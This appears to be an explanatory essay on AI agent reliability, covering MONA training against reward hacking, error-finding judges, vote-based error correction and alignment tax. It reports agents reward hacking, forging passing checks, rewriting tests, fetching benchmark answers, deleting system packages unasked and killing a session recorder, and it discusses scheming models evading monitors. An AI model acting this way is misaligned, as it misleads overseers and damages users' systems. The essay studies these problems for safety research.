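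A wider span lets the agent learn from any error whose effects show up within it. In the same illustration, suppose the overseer misses half of the delayed errors, and half of these errors show their effects within 20 steps and half of the rest within another 20. Widening the span from one step to 20 would lengthen the horizon from about 364 steps to 478, and widening it to 40 would lengthen the horizon to 565. But with a span of 40, the agent could also learn any hack that brings reward within 40 steps.

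Camera Dropbox shows the same trade-off. As the researchers widened the span, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they added random noise to the forecasts, the agent needed a wider span to do the task well, and without forecasts it needed a wider span to do the task at all. Even with very noisy forecasts, they could find a span that gave good performance without the hack. They also varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera, up to three, and the more it needed, the wider the span could safely be. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate the safe span this way, and would have to guess cautiously.

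A longer span doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the best path and scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. When the span is longer than one step, later rewards can also affect earlier choices indirectly, by changing how the agent will act within the span.

Making each step larger has a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Shah suggests that one step might contain about 100 clicks and keystrokes for an agent that operates a computer. A task of 1,000 such actions would then need only ten forecasts, though each would be harder to make.

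Replacing the forecast with a trial run reintroduces the problem that MONA is meant to solve. In such a trial, a fixed copy of the model finishes the task after each step, and the developer uses the result as the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on Loan Applications, the agent again learned the hack, wording its summaries so that the fixed model would make decisions based on nationality.

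### Replications and longer tasks

Independent work on MONA seems scarce. Heath repackaged the Camera Dropbox code and replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the intended behaviour and the other the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time.

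Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so we can't infer from the apparently enormous alignment tax how much reliability an agent would lose after full training. Most of his results also come from single runs, and he acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment does show that moving from perfect forecasts to learned ones is a practical problem that the original results leave open.

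Neither paper reports results from runs of hundreds of steps. The tests with language models have two steps, too few to reveal one extra error per thousand steps, and Camera Dropbox ends after 50 moves. Any loss of performance on long tasks is therefore still an inference from how the method works.

### Is the cost worth paying?

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They accept that it will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training, and think it is most useful when developers can't trust either their measure of the outcome or their ability to spot a dangerous step. For now, they would rather improve monitoring and fix hacks as they appear. They make an exception for cases where even a few well-disguised failures would be intolerable, because training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it.

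In the discussion of the post in early 2025, Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking. That is harder to say now, because METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's time horizon. But METR detected that cheating, so it isn't yet an example of the hidden, multi-step hacking that MONA was designed to prevent.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined essentially the same idea about two years before the paper. He agreed that it should stop developers from rewarding small grabs for power that they fail to notice. His main doubt was about capability. He thought that for AI powerful enough that safety really matters, the alignment tax would be very large and perhaps infinite, meaning that a system trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. His reason was that he expected such AI to learn much as a human brain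 does, and he said the conclusion might not apply to language models. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from its training text, so it has less to discover by trial and error. His doubt applies more strongly to work that nobody has done before, where the overseer has little basis for a forecast.

Byrnes also questioned how much safer the method makes an AI. If the AI can think for hours before proposing each step, training still rewards it for planning well and for predicting what the overseer will approve. Those skills would help a model scheme if it had acquired long-term goals in some other way. Developers could limit the thinking between steps, but the agent might then make more errors.

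In a separate forum exchange, a commenter discussed the AI systems that companies will use to speed up safety research, and doubted that these would have long-term reward hacking that nobody could see. The commenter argued that if MONA's tax was not negligible, developers should spend it instead on using weaker models where they suffice, or on controls that keep an untrusted model from doing harm. The commenter would reconsider if the tax were tiny, or if there were decent evidence of invisible, potentially catastrophic hacks that MONA would prevent.

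One of MONA's developers replied that people can measure the benefit of fixing a problem they haven't noticed. Ordinary training might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. When the program later fails, its owners blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they tried an agent trained with MONA and found that its code caused fewer bugs, they would have a reason to switch even if they never identified the hack. The commenter found this plausible, particularly once such failures start to appear in real use. If the owners also counted how many long jobs each agent finished, the same comparison would show how much performance they gave up by using MONA.

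Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that many important tasks provide no outcomes to train on, which also favours MONA. For such tasks, the horizon that outcome training would have achieved is the wrong standard for MONA. A participant in the discussion of the post argued that even when a project produces a result, a model can more easily fool a person about the result of several weeks' work than about a single step.

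The same participant suggested having AI debaters help a human choose between possible next steps, and telling the human to prefer several steps that make sense over one leap that doesn't, even if the leap is correct. That would keep the agent's plans understandable, but the extra steps would probably make the agent somewhat less reliable.

The MONA developer also told the sceptical commenter that developers who wait until they need MONA will do badly at first, because they won't have learned how to give useful approval. He agreed that nobody should use it in production yet, but wanted people to practise in the meantime.

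## Safety measures that raise reliability

MONA may shorten an agent's horizon, but compounding also magnifies small gains. Suppose a developer trains an agent to check its work, mainly to stop it from doing damage. The checks add 10 per cent more steps but cut the error rate per step by 20 per cent. The total risk of failure on a task is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of its old value, so the horizon is about 14 per cent longer (1/0.88 ≈ 1.14).

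The table applies these invented figures to an agent that used to make one unrepaired error per thousand steps. The last column assumes that failed runs do no harm and that the agent retries until it succeeds.

| Steps the task used to take | Success without checks | Success with checks | Change in computation per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 10% more |
| 100 | 90.5% | 91.6% | 9% more |
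| 693 | 50.0% | 54.3% | 1% more |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 17.2% | 13% less |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 40% less |

On a benchmark of ten-step tasks, the checks would seem to waste a tenth of the agent's computation. On tasks longer than about 800 steps, they save more computation by preventing failed attempts than they use. Leike's performance tax, which he measures in computing power, is therefore positive on short tasks and negative on long ones.

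If horizons double every four months, a 14 per cent longer horizon equals about three weeks of progress. A gain of this size is as hard to detect as a similar loss. Detecting it by comparing overall success rates would take about 2,100 runs of each version on 693-step tasks, or about 100,000 on ten-step tasks.

### Is there room for improvement?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that plenty of gains like this remain to be found, even though developers have a commercial reason to look for them. They tested 15 models released over about two years by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 simulated airline-service tasks.

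Their reliability score covers whole tasks, not individual steps. It averages consistency between repeated runs, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent that completes a task in a fraction p of its attempts has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

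In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, one agent completed 27.6 per cent of its tasks and scored 0.76 for reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0 per cent and scored only 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged well behind capability. This comparison makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a percentage and a composite index need not rise at the same pace, and every agent already scored at least 0.84 for robustness. It is more persuasive that, on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

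The match between confidence and success did improve noticeably, as did obedience to rules. Rabanser and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that developers trained for both. If they are right, reliability improves where developers aim for it, and a safety measure designed to improve it could produce a gain that ordinary progress would not.

### Checking work and keeping to the task

A check is most useful when it tells the agent something new. Rahman and colleagues found that after its first mistake, an agent solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent it never noticed the mistake. When the mistake caused no visible failure, the agent caught it in about one run in seven.

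On software tasks, agents missed 76 per cent of first mistakes in their reasoning but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19 per cent of the time. So asking a coding agent to reread its reasoning will probably help less than having it run another test. A command-line agent may gain more from making backups, since it already notices many of its errors but can't undo them. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, and Rahman and colleagues describe these figures as directional because the samples were smaller than for their main results.

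Keeping an agent to its assigned task should prevent some of the errors it can't repair. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their 2,518 runs. None was necessary for the task, 75 per cent were irreversible, and in 97 per cent the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of disk space or context. One agent deleted the packages installed on the system it was working on.

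These runs averaged about 31 steps, so agents took an irreversible unsafe action roughly once in 1,600 steps. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent would have a 50% chance of taking one within about 1,100 steps. The estimate is rough because the AI judges that classified the actions often disagreed about which were unsafe, but it suggests that staying within scope could matter a great deal on long jobs. A test of task success would not measure much of this benefit, since some of the damage occurred in runs that passed.

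The Princeton results also suggest that obeying rules and getting work done are compatible. The six most reliable agents followed all the rules on 94 to 99 per cent of tasks, while the least accurate agent did so on 67 per cent. This doesn't show that training an agent to obey rules makes it more capable, because one of the rules was to charge and refund the correct amounts, and an agent could break that rule through poor arithmetic alone.

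### Admitting uncertainty or failure

Under METR's method, a run still counts as a failure if the agent says it couldn't finish, but the admission helps the user. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 long jobs. It flags 40 of the 50 failures as doubtful and wrongly flags 10 of the successes. A user who accepts only the unflagged work gets 40 good results and 10 bad ones, so a fifth of the accepted work is bad, compared with half if the user had accepted everything. The user can then spend time on the 50 flagged jobs, 40 of which are failures.

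This works only if the agent can tell its failures from its successes, a skill called discrimination. An agent that completes 80 per cent of its tasks could report 80 per cent confidence in every one. Its confidence would be well calibrated but wouldn't show which tasks had failed. Researchers measure discrimination as the share of random pairs, each with one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident in the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The agents in the Princeton tracker scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent was among the lowest, at 0.54.

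An agent can also doubt itself too much. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that on a reasoning and web-search benchmark, older models were overconfident at every level of confidence, while GPT-5.4 and the latest Claude models were, if anything, underconfident. Training an underconfident model to stop whenever it is unsure would end many runs needlessly. It would be better to let the agent finish, where that is safe, and report its doubts with the result.

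### Not gaming the tests

Some agents in Rahman and colleagues' collection wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. They did so most often on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. The Princeton team found many cases of agents going straight to a website that held the answers to GAIA. The team blocked the common sources of answers and removed a copy of the answers that its own software had left where agents could access it.

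Training against such behaviour could make an agent more reliable because tests are one of its main ways of finding its own mistakes. An agent that rewrites a failing test, as in the login example, may build all its later work on broken code. But an evaluator who had counted the fake successes as real would record this improvement as a loss, as the example of Sol showed.

### Finding the first mistake

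Since agents so often miss their own errors, a developer could have a second model look for them. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, in which a judge has to find the first mistake. The best of six leading models identified the exact step in only 26.8 per cent of failed software runs and 32.3 per cent of failed command-line runs, though the models were often within three steps of it.

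Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the judges made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of failed software runs, though about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 per cent of the failed runs.

The team then trained its own judge, Scout, from a model with 4 billion parameters. Scout first learned from worked analyses of 1,904 runs, and then by reinforcement learning, with this reward on failed runs:

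0.7 × (share of correct steps recognised × share of wrong steps recognised) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right.

Multiplying the two shares matters because most steps are correct. A judge that called every step correct would get a reward of zero, whereas averaging the shares would give it one half even though it found no mistakes.

Scout found the first mistake in new software and command-line runs more often than the leading models did. It could also find first mistakes in scientific tasks, which its training did not include. The team also used Scout to choose among finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a single attempt by Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time. Choosing from five attempts per task, Scout raised the success rate to 90.2 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3 per cent with the same attempts. Under the constant-error formula, Scout's improvement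 is equivalent to nearly doubling the horizon.

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent, and a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash already scored 76.8. Choosing among attempts also means paying for all of them, and it is possible only when the attempts can't interfere with each other or with the outside world. For example, five copies of an agent can each repair a separate copy of a program, but if all five processed the same customer's refund, the customer would be refunded five times.

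Rahman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using such a judge during a run so the agent can go back before the error spreads. False alarms would be more of a problem there, because a long run contains many correct steps. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them and each false alarm added ten steps, the task would become a tenth longer. The judge would then have to prevent more than about 9 per cent of the remaining risk to be worth using.

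### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a more radical way to catch errors. A team mostly from the technology company Cognizant had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

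The system, called MAKER, gave each move to a fresh call to the model. The call contained the rules, a general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, so the model never saw a long history of its own mistakes. Several calls proposed each move, and the system accepted a proposal once it was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the accepted move is right with probability

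pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If one call in a thousand is wrong, an agent that doesn't use voting has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million and gives the agent a 35 per cent chance. A lead of three reduces the error rate to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9 per cent. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each step of a much longer task needs only a few more votes. The team used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and solved the puzzle without an error.

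Voting can fail when the calls make the same mistake. If a wrong move is more likely than the right one at some step, more votes make the system more likely to choose the wrong one. The team found more shared errors than they would expect if the calls erred independently, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce these errors, the system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

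The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and the model could propose a move many times before one was carried out. An ordinary coding task has none of these advantages. Two good repairs to a login page may have almost no code in common, so a vote that requires identical answers would not produce a winner. Someone also has to divide the job into steps, and the hardest errors may occur at that stage. In preliminary work, the team had models divide the multiplication of large numbers into steps themselves, and it calls the results promising.

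The team also argues that dividing work this finely would make AI safer, because each call would have little information and little influence, developers could audit it easily, and small models could do most of the work. The experiment did not test these claims. They are plausible for the calls that move a single disk, but in a real project the model that drew up the plan would still have access to the whole job.

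### Erratic and consistent errors

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it keeps mistakes that most attempts share. Its value on long tasks therefore depends on which kind is more common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Error combines bias, which pushes every attempt in the same wrong direction, with variance, which makes attempts differ erratically. Variance's share of the total error is called "incoherence". If bias² is 0.05 and variance is 0.15, the error is 0.20 and the incoherence is 75 per cent. Averaging five independent attempts would reduce the variance to 0.03 but leave bias² at 0.05, for a total error of 0.08.

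The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on exam questions, software problems and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was erratic. This was also true when a model reasoned for longer than usual about a given question, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones.

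This is compatible with METR's data, in which repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed. An agent can fail a task every time and still make a different mistake each time. But the two findings lead to different expectations about voting. If the agent almost never finds the right answer, combining its attempts won't help, however much they vary.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. This is encouraging for ordinary errors on long tasks, because checking and voting work best against erratic mistakes. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the method needs a known correct answer, and the authors acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about hidden objectives. A scheming model that gave correct answers throughout the test would add nothing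 to the measured error.

### Can the alignment tax be negative?

If a safety measure lengthens the horizon, its alignment tax appears to be negative. OpenAI claimed a negative alignment tax for process supervision in mathematics. Some alignment researchers make the argument more broadly, noting that GPT-4 became both safer and far more useful after training on human preferences. They hope to find safety techniques so useful that even a developer who cared only about profit would have to adopt them to compete.

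Critics object that the tax can't fall below zero, because a developer would adopt the useful part of such a technique anyway. Suppose the checks in the opening example look only for mistakes, and the developer adds another check for actions outside the agent's assigned task. The new check adds another 1 per cent of the original number of steps and doesn't prevent any task failures. The total risk is then 1.11 × 0.8 = 0.888 of the original. The horizon is still nearly 13 per cent longer than with no checks, but 0.9 per cent shorter than with only the checks for mistakes. A company that cared only about performance would therefore keep the checks for mistakes and drop the new one.

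Training on human preferences can be divided similarly. Raters reward a model both for being helpful and for refusing dangerous requests. Most of the gain in usefulness presumably comes from rewarding helpfulness, and a developer could ask raters to ignore whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

The objection holds for measures that a developer can split in this way, but it is less convincing when the same behaviour provides both benefits. An agent that makes a backup before deleting files protects the user's data and improves its own chance of recovering from a mistake, and no version that takes less work provides only the second benefit. The objection also depends on developers already knowing about the useful part. If they learn of it from safety research, that research has improved their product, even if they would have adopted the technique for profit alone.

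The two comparisons suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to add a complete set of checks to an agent that has none should compare the checked agent with the unchecked one. Someone predicting whether competitors will skimp on safety should compare it with the best agent those competitors could build without the safety part of the checks. A developer also loses out if the checks lengthen the horizon by 14 per cent but the same money, spent another way, could have lengthened it by 20 per cent.

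A negative tax on many safety measures also wouldn't mean that safe AI is easier to build than unsafe AI. The measures with a negative tax might all deal with ordinary mistakes, while the ones needed against scheming still have a high tax.

### Reliable agents and safe agents

Making an agent more reliable also makes it more likely to complete harmful plans. When an agent has bad aims, its mistakes protect other people, and a measure that prevents some of those mistakes reduces that protection. Suppose a harmful plan takes 2,000 steps. An agent that makes one unrepaired error per thousand steps has a 13.5 per cent chance of completing it. If a reliability measure halves the error rate, the chance rises to 36.8 per cent.

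Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They also leave their safety measure out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. The safety measure covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results, but not what the agent is trying to do.

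The candidate measures in this section differ in how much they could do about scheming. None of the studies tested these measures against a scheming model, so these judgements are based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Ordinary mistakes | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one's own work | Catches slips the agent would want to fix | No direct help, since the agent would approve its own covert action |
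| Admitting uncertainty or failure | Tells the user which results to check | Helps if the honesty extends to things the agent did on purpose |
| Keeping to the assigned task | Prevents needless and often irreversible damage | Helps if the agent also keeps to it when it thinks nobody is watching |
| Not gaming tests | Keeps test failures visible | Helps against one kind of deception, unless the agent learns to hide it |
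| A separate model that looks for errors | Catches mistakes the agent has missed | Helps if it can recognise a deliberate, well-disguised action |
| Dividing the work and voting | Removes errors that vary between attempts | Narrow tasks leave less room to plan, but voting fails if the copies share an aim |

A separate judge looks the most promising of these, because it doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. But Scout learned from ordinary mistakes, and a scheming agent would try to make each harmful step look reasonable. A developer would have to train and test such a judge on deliberate deception before relying on it to catch a scheming agent.

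Developers can enforce keeping to the assigned task from outside, by limiting what the agent can do. In one run that Rahman and colleagues audited, an agent killed the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to escape observation. Denying it permission to stop the recording would have prevented this whatever its reason.
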